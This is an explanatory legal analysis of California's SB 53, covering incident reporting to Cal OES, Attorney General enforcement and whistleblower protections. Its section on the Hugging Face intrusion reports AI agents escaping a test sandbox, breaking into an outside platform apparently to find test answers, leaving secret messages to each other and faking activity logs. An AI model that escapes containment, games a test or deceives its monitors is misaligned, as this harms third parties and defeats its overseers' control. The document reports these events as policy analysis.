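# How Cal OES and the California Attorney General Divide the Work Under SB 53

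## The law, the two agencies and what Cal OES receives

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Act), is a California law that requires companies building the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. A year before signing it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, also by Senator Scott Wiener, that would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. The Act creates no new regulator and instead splits the work between two existing state agencies.

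The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to disasters and runs its cybersecurity center. The Attorney General, the state's elected chief law officer, heads the California Department of Justice. Roughly, developers report to Cal OES, some of their employees may report to the Attorney General, and only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties.

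The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Both tiers must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company manages catastrophic risk, and send Cal OES summaries about their internal use of models.

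| Task | Cal OES | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Incident reports from frontier developers and the public; internal-use summaries from large frontier developers | Reports from covered employees (those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) |
| Reviews | Must review developers' incident reports; may review the public's | Covered employees' reports |
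| Sues | No power under the Act | Alone can sue for the Act's civil penalties |
| Reports each year, from January 2027 | Anonymized information on the incidents it has reviewed | Anonymized information on the employee reports it has reviewed |

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk", so that definition comes first. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

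- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

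A critical safety incident is then any of these:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or unauthorized modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

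The first and third kinds require death or bodily injury. The second requires harm, and on a natural reading the harm must be catastrophic in scale, though it can be property damage alone. Only the fourth can occur without any harm. The theft of a model's weights therefore creates no duty to report if the thief does no harm with them.

The bill covered more incidents two months before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of 16 July, describes a version that included any unauthorized access to the weights, loss of control that damaged property, and deception even without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of 11 September, describes the narrower list and lists the limit to incidents "that actually result in harm" among the changes made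 to address opponents' concerns.

The Act's Labor Code provisions keep a slightly broader list, which covers all foundation models and includes theft of model weights that damages property. That list only helps define who is a covered employee and does not widen what a developer must report.

### How a report reaches Cal OES

Cal OES invites both frontier developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially through a secure online portal, linked from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting follows a recommendation from the expert working group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto. The group argued that combining the two would gather the most evidence.

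The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES leads. Under section 8586.5 of the Government Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the center's main mission is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that could damage the state's economy, critical infrastructure or computer networks. Its members include the Highway Patrol, the FBI and the Attorney General's office, but membership does not carry a right under the Act to read incident reports.

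An incident report has four required items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The July version of the bill had only the first three items. Under the second item, the developer must explain why its own incident meets the legal definition. The list doesn't separately require the model's name, the cause of the incident or the steps the developer has taken since. A developer can include these details in its statement, but a statement without them would seem to satisfy the text.

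The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A company that learns on 1 March of an incident that began in January has until 16 March. If it learns more after filing, it may send an amended report but need not. The Act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold.

The deadline is shorter when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A developer that discovers such a risk must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The appropriate authority depends on the nature of the incident and on what other law requires. The Act mentions law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction, but does not name Cal OES here. A developer whose model had helped someone make a biological weapon might therefore call the police or the FBI without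 telling Cal OES that day.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the reason in its September analysis: law enforcement can respond swiftly in ways that Cal OES may not be able to. Its staff also read the two deadlines as cumulative, meaning that a developer that has alerted the police must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days. The Act is a little less clear, since it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the emergency rule, but it does not expressly excuse the later report.

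The emergency rule applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, so the event must already be one of the four kinds. Three of those involve harm that has already happened. The rule therefore covers an incident that is still unfolding, or a model caught deceiving its developer in a dangerous way, but not a near miss that fits none of the definitions.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

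Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, including models the public may never have seen. The Act requires this because developers often use their newest models internally, for research or for writing code, before releasing them, and the transparency reports they must publish are due only on release.

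By default, a developer must send Cal OES a summary every three months. It may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing. The Act does not define "reasonable", require Cal OES to approve the schedule, or specify what a summary must contain. The nearest thing to a standard for the contents is the developer's frontier AI framework, which must describe how the developer assesses and manages internal-use risk, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

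The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their own websites. The September amendments replaced this requirement with one to send Cal OES confidential summaries, another change that the committee's staff listed as a response to opponents. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the documents from unauthorized access. The change to confidential summaries was a real loss for the public, who could otherwise have read the assessments online.

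### What Cal OES does with the information

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a frontier developer submits. It may choose whether to review reports from the public, so it can set aside mistaken or frivolous ones. The Act does not specify what a review involves, how long it may take or what should follow from it, and it does not expressly require Cal OES to review the internal-use summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, counts the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. Michael Chen, a co-author of the report, now works at Cal OES.

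The review's only regular product is an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The report excludes the internal-use summaries and any submissions from the public that Cal OES chose not to review. If there are few incidents, which is likely because the definitions are strict, Cal OES may also find it hard to give much detail without identifying the company involved.

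The first annual report is not yet due. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, gives a due date of 1 January 2027 and listed no filing as of August 2026. Under the Act, however, the duty to report only begins on that date, whereas the Department of Technology must deliver a separate report on the Act's definitions "on or before" it. A report that arrived later in January would miss the register's date without clearly breaching the Act.

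Cal OES may make rules only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer may then declare to Cal OES that it will comply by following the federal standard, which need not require any report to California. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates the Act. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions for designation.

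The Act does not give Cal OES the common regulatory powers to fine developers, sue them or compel them to produce documents. Cal OES can ask for more information if a report is thin, but the Act does not require the developer to answer, and Cal OES cannot penalize a developer that fails to report. Only the Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, can seek the civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The Act's transmission clause allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to other parts of government.

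### How the reports moved from the Attorney General to Cal OES

This separation came late. Under the bill as it stood on 8 July 2025, the Attorney General would have set up the reporting mechanism, received developers' reports within 15 days and reviewed them. The Attorney General could also have adopted regulations to change which developers the law covered. On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have had the Attorney General also produce an annual summary of incident and whistleblower reports. The Attorney General would then have held the incident reports, the employees' reports and the power to sue.

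Amendments of 5 September ended that arrangement. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists incident reporting to Cal OES among their effects. The Attorney General kept responsibility for employees' reports and lawsuits but lost the power to adjust the law's scope. The Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the Legislature. The rewrite was so hurried that the analysis Assembly members had before their floor vote, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), is inconsistent. Its summary says incidents are reported to Cal OES, while Wiener's own statement still says they are reported to the Attorney General.

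None of these September analyses explains why the bill moved incident reports to Cal OES. The Assembly privacy committee's staff listed the concessions to opponents, including the end of the Attorney General's rulemaking power and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but did not include the move to Cal OES. The Senate analysts noted that Cal OES already housed the Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates information sharing. That would be a sensible reason for the choice, but the analysts did not present it as one.

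### Staff and money

Both agencies are large, and SB 53 is a very small part of what they do. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on 5 March, sets out the Governor's proposals for the 2026-27 fiscal year. That fiscal year began in July, six months after the Act took effect.

| | Cal OES | Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
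| Proposed positions for SB 53 | 2 | 8 |
| Proposed funding for SB 53 | $618,000 a year | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| Proposed positions, whole agency | 1,914 | 6,093 |

The subcommittee's staff recommended holding both proposals open for a later decision. The two positions at Cal OES were to set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The same budget proposed two more positions for a separate task at the Cybersecurity Integration Center, a guide to sharing information about AI and cyber threats that is also due by 1 January 2027.

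While the bill was before the Legislature, the Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff, at about $2 million a year, for work that included setting up the reporting mechanisms and reviewing incident reports. That work then went to Cal OES, but the proposal still had eight positions. The department still has the employees' reports, its own annual report and all the litigation, and a single lawsuit against a large AI company could occupy a team of that size. The bill's fiscal analysis did not include Cal OES's costs because the amendments that gave it the job came too late.

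## How the Attorney General enforces the law

The Attorney General enforces SB 53 by going to court. Under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for any of four listed failures, and only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, after its models had hacked another company, he relied on two older and broader laws.

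### The four failures

The first failure is not publishing or sending a required document. A large frontier developer must publish its frontier AI framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send Cal OES its internal-use summaries. The penalty applies to failing to publish or transmit a "compliant" document, so an incomplete document can also be a violation. A framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors, and a framework that omitted either would not comply. It is harder to tell whether a vague paragraph on a topic is enough, because the framework only has to describe the company's approach.

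The second failure is a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it complies with its own framework. The statement need not appear in a required document, so a blog post or an interview could count. The Act excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim is not protected.

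The third violation is failing to report an incident as the Act requires. This covers the 15-day report to Cal OES and, because it is in the same section, the 24-hour warning about imminent danger. There is no good-faith exception, so a developer that doesn't report a critical safety incident because it sincerely but wrongly decided the event wasn't one has still broken the rule. Its sincerity might reduce the penalty.

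The fourth failure is a developer not following its own framework. The law makes a company's published promises legally binding, but the company chooses what to promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September 2025 analysis that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop training at a defined level of danger. The rule is therefore strictest for the developers that commit to the most. A developer can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

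The Attorney General must also find out about a violation before suing over it. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. That seems right for the framework in particular, since outsiders can check whether a company has published one but can rarely tell whether the company follows it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

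### Who can face a penalty, and how much

A smaller frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, publish a basic transparency report and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it fails to do so, it breaks the law but owes no penalty under section 22757.15, which applies only to large frontier developers.

Revenue, not funding or computing power, determines which frontier developers can be penalized. A well-financed laboratory with a frontier model but little revenue could conceal an incident that injured someone without risking a penalty under the Act. The revenue threshold was lower for most of the bill's history; the September amendments raised it from $100 million to $500 million.

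The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the threshold, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version would have been 2% at the threshold. A single penalty under the current maximum is unlikely to change a large company's plans, and the publicity of a lawsuit may worry it more.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the cap. The Act sets no minimum, lists no factors for judging severity, and does not raise the cap for repeat offenders. It also does not define how to count violations, which could matter more than the cap.

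A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue discovers on 1 March that a model it was using internally has escaped its control and shut down a factory's ventilation, injuring two workers. A loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident, so the developer must report it to Cal OES by 16 March, but it files nothing. The developer also promised in its framework that staff would suspend any model that escapes control, but they leave this one running. In April the company announces that it has followed its framework all year.

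| What the developer did | Failure under section 22757.15 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Filed no incident report | Failing to report an incident | $1 million |
| Left the model running | Not following its own framework | $1 million |
| Announced that it had followed the framework | False or misleading statement | $1 million |
| **Total** | **Three violations** | **$3 million** |

The total is 0.15% of the developer's revenue, assuming each failure counts once. If a court counted every day without a report as a new violation, the maximum penalty for the missing report alone would reach $30 million by 15 April. The text does not clearly support a daily count, and legislatures that want one usually specify it. If the same developer had revenue of $400 million, the maximum penalty would be zero.

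The Act sets no time limit for penalty suits either. California's general rule, in section 340 of the Code of Civil Procedure, gives the state one year to sue for a penalty under a statute, and it probably applies here. One year is short for a disclosure law, because a developer that hid an incident for longer could argue that the suit was too late. The Attorney General would then have to argue that the year began only on discovery or that the failure to report was a continuing violation.

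A defendant can also argue that the Act strictly conflicts with the terms of its contract with a federal government entity, or that federal law preempts the Act. The Act does not apply where either is true.

### The Unfair Competition Law

The Attorney General can also use the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts have long allowed plaintiffs to base an "unlawful" claim on the violation of another statute, and SB 53 could be that statute. The Act's text helps the argument because it makes the Act's duties cumulative with duties under other law and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

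| | SB 53's own penalties | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be sued | Large frontier developers | Any business |
| Who can sue | Attorney General only | Attorney General, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers, and private parties who lost money or property |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, in suits by public officials |
| Other remedies | None in section 22757.15 | Court orders to stop a practice; restitution |
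| Time limit | Probably one year | Four years |

This route could close much of the gap in penalties for smaller developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that fails to report an incident has still violated the Act, so its conduct is unlawful even though section 22757.15 sets no penalty for it. The developer would reply that the Legislature deliberately spared smaller companies and that the Attorney General should not get around that choice. It would have a point about the Legislature's intentions, but California's Supreme Court has not generally required the statute underlying an unfair competition claim to provide its own remedy. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court allowed private plaintiffs to base such a claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it.

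The same reasoning weakens the rule that only the Attorney General may sue. That rule covers the "civil penalty described in this section", and a district attorney who sued under the Unfair Competition Law would be seeking a different penalty.

These penalties are much smaller, however. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General has more to gain from court orders, because a judge can order a company to change how it tests its models, and section 22757.15 does not provide for such orders.

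### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

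The attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later lawsuit. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

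Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public facts support him on the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its models, but no account of the hack mentions death or bodily injury. An autonomous cyberattack is the kind of conduct that can count as a catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below catastrophic scale.

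The fourth kind, a model's deception of its own developer, is a much closer match. Mission Local describes an independent report by the AI research nonprofit METR, which found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique that subverts a developer's monitoring.

The Act excludes deception of the developer only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without human direction is some evidence of that risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents were searching for test answers and reached five customer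 datasets, which is far less serious than a billion-dollar disaster.

The case for a duty to report is therefore arguable, and stronger than Snow's answer suggests. Snow gave that answer about two weeks before METR's findings came out, but Cal OES did not publicly change its position afterwards. In September, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The Act does not bind the Attorney General to that view, so the Attorney General could still sue for a failure to report, but OpenAI would cite it in its defense.

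If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it by 21 July, its report was due by 5 August. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name Cal OES. Neither that statement nor Snow's testimony shows whether OpenAI filed a report anyway.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. Such rules would have applied to the July test. They might also burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI, which had already begun paying for such safeguards.

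### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state Department of Justice was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. The power to demand documents comes from general California law, not SB 53, so the Attorney General can use it whether or not an incident was reportable.

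On 16 November Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the preceding weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies.

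According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Most of the 80 may not have been reportable under SB 53, since a loss of control that injures nobody usually falls outside its definitions. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

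The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. It does not cite SB 53. Press accounts of the suit name the same two laws and report the $2,500 penalties, not SB 53's. The unfair competition claim could still rely partly on a breach of SB 53, because a violation of any law can count as an "unlawful" practice.

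Two of the allegations closely resemble failures that SB 53 penalizes. Misleading the public about safeguards could count as a false statement about the management of catastrophic risk, and breaking internal policies could breach the framework. But the Attorney General would have to prove more under SB 53. The statements would have to concern catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and OpenAI could plead good faith. The broken policies would have to be part of its published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. This may explain why Bonta chose the older law, although it would not have prevented him from suing under both.

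The state is asking a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the practices. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting misleading statements separately could raise that total a great deal, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably still cost the company more than the penalties.

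OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so, which appears to conflict with the complaint's account of the subpoenas. The company also pointed to its own technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards across its research systems. OpenAI said it had notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

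The suit does not prevent the Attorney General from seeking SB 53's penalties later. If the one-year limit applies and runs from the date of each violation, claims over OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 would begin to expire in July 2027.

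## How employees report to the Attorney General

Employees often have information that outsiders lack, such as whether a developer follows its own framework. The California Legislature therefore added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect certain employees of frontier developers who report concerns to the Attorney General.

### Who can report, and about what

Covered employees are those "responsible for" the risk of critical safety incidents, but it is unclear how many people that includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out a narrow reading, which covers only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk, and a broad one, which covers anyone with some responsibility for information security. The broad reading is possible because the Labor Code's list of incidents includes theft of model weights that results in property damage. The Act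 requires courts to construe it liberally, which favors the broad reading.

The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from coverage, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who probe a model for dangerous behavior) therefore have no protection under these sections.

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

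- the developer's activities create a catastrophic risk that puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger";
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules in the Business and Professions Code.

A covered employee can report under the first ground even if the developer has broken no law and no harm has occurred. Suppose a model repeatedly escapes its test environment without hurting anyone. The developer probably has no duty to report this to Cal OES, but a covered employee may tell the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the next escape could lead to a billion-dollar cyberattack.

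The text of SB 53 supports Senator Wiener's view, which he gave to the San Francisco Public Press, that protection applies "before or after" harm. The newspaper's December 2025 investigation took the stricter view that employees are generally protected only once someone has been hurt, unless they predict a catastrophe. But the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, only helps determine which employees are covered and does not limit what they may report.

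Under the second ground, an employee can report a problem such as a missing transparency report or a misleading statement without showing that anyone is at risk.

### Where a covered employee can report

The Act protects reports to four kinds of recipient. Outside the company, these are the Attorney General and any federal authority. Inside it, they are anyone with authority over the employee and any other covered employee with the power to look into, uncover or fix the problem. The Act does not expressly protect reports to the press, even in an emergency.

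Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "Attorney General" might mean the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The Act very likely means the state Attorney General, because the same section lets employees use that office's hotline. It is unclear whether a member of Congress qualifies, because the Act does not define "federal authority".

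A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports, or punish an employee for making one. It must also give covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can do this with a permanent workplace notice, which must reach new and remote staff too, or with a yearly written notice that every covered employee acknowledges.

Large frontier developers must also run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the employee has accused.

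An employee needs only good faith to use the internal process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee whose concern is honest but poorly founded could therefore use the process properly, be identified and fired, and have no claim under the Act. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, and the Act does not expressly forbid them from trying.

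The Attorney General has no similar duty to keep an employee informed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* contrasts California's approach with the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which sets deadlines of seven days and three months.

### Choosing between the Attorney General and Cal OES

Anyone, including an employee, can report an incident through Cal OES's public portal, but Cal OES is not one of the four recipients. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, determines whether an employee who reports there is protected.

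Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government or law enforcement agency, or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. Because Cal OES is a government agency, this protection covers reporting a violation of SB 53 to Cal OES, but it doesn't cover reporting a danger that breaks no law.

| Who reports, and what | Protected if reporting to the Attorney General? | Protected if reporting to Cal OES? |
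|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, catastrophic danger without a violation | Yes, under SB 53 | No |
| Covered employee, violation of SB 53 | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
| Other employee, catastrophic danger without a violation | No | No |
| Other employee, violation of SB 53 | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Yes, under section 1102.5 |

Whether section 1102.5 protects an employee can also depend on when they report. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has escaped its control and injured a worker, and no further danger is imminent. An employee who tells Cal OES on 5 March is reporting an incident, but the company has until 16 March to report it and has not yet broken the reporting rule. The employee would probably not be protected unless the incident involved some other violation. An employee who reported on 17 March would be protected if they had reasonable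 cause to believe that the company had filed nothing. Developers therefore have a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report.

The Attorney General is the better choice for most employees because that office can subpoena a company, while Cal OES is not required to review reports from the public. An employee who has found a violation can safely report to both.

The Attorney General has a harder time acting on an employee's report of danger when there is no violation of SB 53 because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the office has no clear mandate to intervene. A public nuisance claim is one possible route, since the one in the November lawsuit against OpenAI does not depend on a breach of SB 53.

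Guides for professionals have confused the two agencies. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, written for lawyers, wrongly says that developers send incident reports to the Attorney General. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the Cal OES mechanism as a system for whistleblowers. An employee who relied on that description could report to Cal OES without being protected from retaliation. Cal OES's web page for the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offers confidential submission but does not mention retaliation or the Attorney General's hotline.

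### The whistleblower hotline

Covered employees may report on either ground through the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which takes calls about possible legal violations by any company. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, sets the hotline's rules.

During the "initial review" of a call, the Attorney General or the agency handling it must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. The section does not define how long the initial review lasts or require confidentiality afterward. SB 53 separately exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot use that law to obtain them. The exemption does not stop the state from sharing a report with other parts of government.

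The Attorney General must refer each call to the appropriate government authority "for review and possible investigation". For a suspected violation of SB 53, that would usually be the Attorney General's own lawyers, since only they can seek the Act's penalties. The appropriate authority is less obvious for a danger that breaks no law.

A hotline call or its referral cannot by itself start the time limit for filing a lawsuit. This could help the Attorney General, who probably has only one year to sue for SB 53's penalties. If a court held that the year began when the state discovered a violation, a developer could not use a hotline call alone to show the date of discovery.

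SB 53 relies on the general hotline and does not require hotline staff to know anything about AI. In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* proposed a dedicated government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. It argued that companies would benefit too, because secure handling would reduce the risk of leaked trade secrets.

### Remedies for retaliation

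A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer, but the National Law Review notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue a developer for breaking the Act's disclosure and reporting rules.

The burden of proof in a retaliation suit favors the employee. The employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. If a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after a report and blames budget cuts, it must show that it would have cut this researcher's job even without the report, not just that the cuts were real.

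The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, for example to stop a dismissal while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether relief is just, the court must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. The developer may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

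A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but the Act does not specify what compensation is available. The Act's remedies are cumulative with those under other state laws, so Regulatory Oversight's reading, which limits relief to injunctions and fees, seems too narrow. An employee who reported a violation can also rely on section 1102.5. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists reinstatement, lost wages and civil penalties among the possible consequences of violating that section.

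SB 53 newly protects covered employees who report only a danger, but their compensation is the least certain because section 1102.5 does not apply. Luskin suggests that California's common-law claim for dismissals that violate public policy may help them.

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to four failures. These do not include retaliating against employees, failing to run the internal reporting process, or failing to notify employees of their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions the penalty and retaliation suits in the same sentence, but they apply to different conduct.

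The general whistleblower law has a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A lawsuit by the employee, or an injunction that keeps the employee at work, is a much greater threat to a large developer.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics object most to the narrow definition of a covered employee. The expert working group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, supported an early draft of the bill and told the San Francisco Public Press that narrowing the definition threatened transparency. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees.

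Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, replied that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and about being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers. Those worries are a better argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting contractors, since a protected report goes only to the government or to someone inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI gives a stronger reason for the definition, which is that the employees responsible for these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But that would also be true of many contractors companies hire to test their models.

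Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written but that the state's interpretation could change that. A broad reading of "covered employee" would help many staff, but it could not easily restore contractors after the Legislature removed them.

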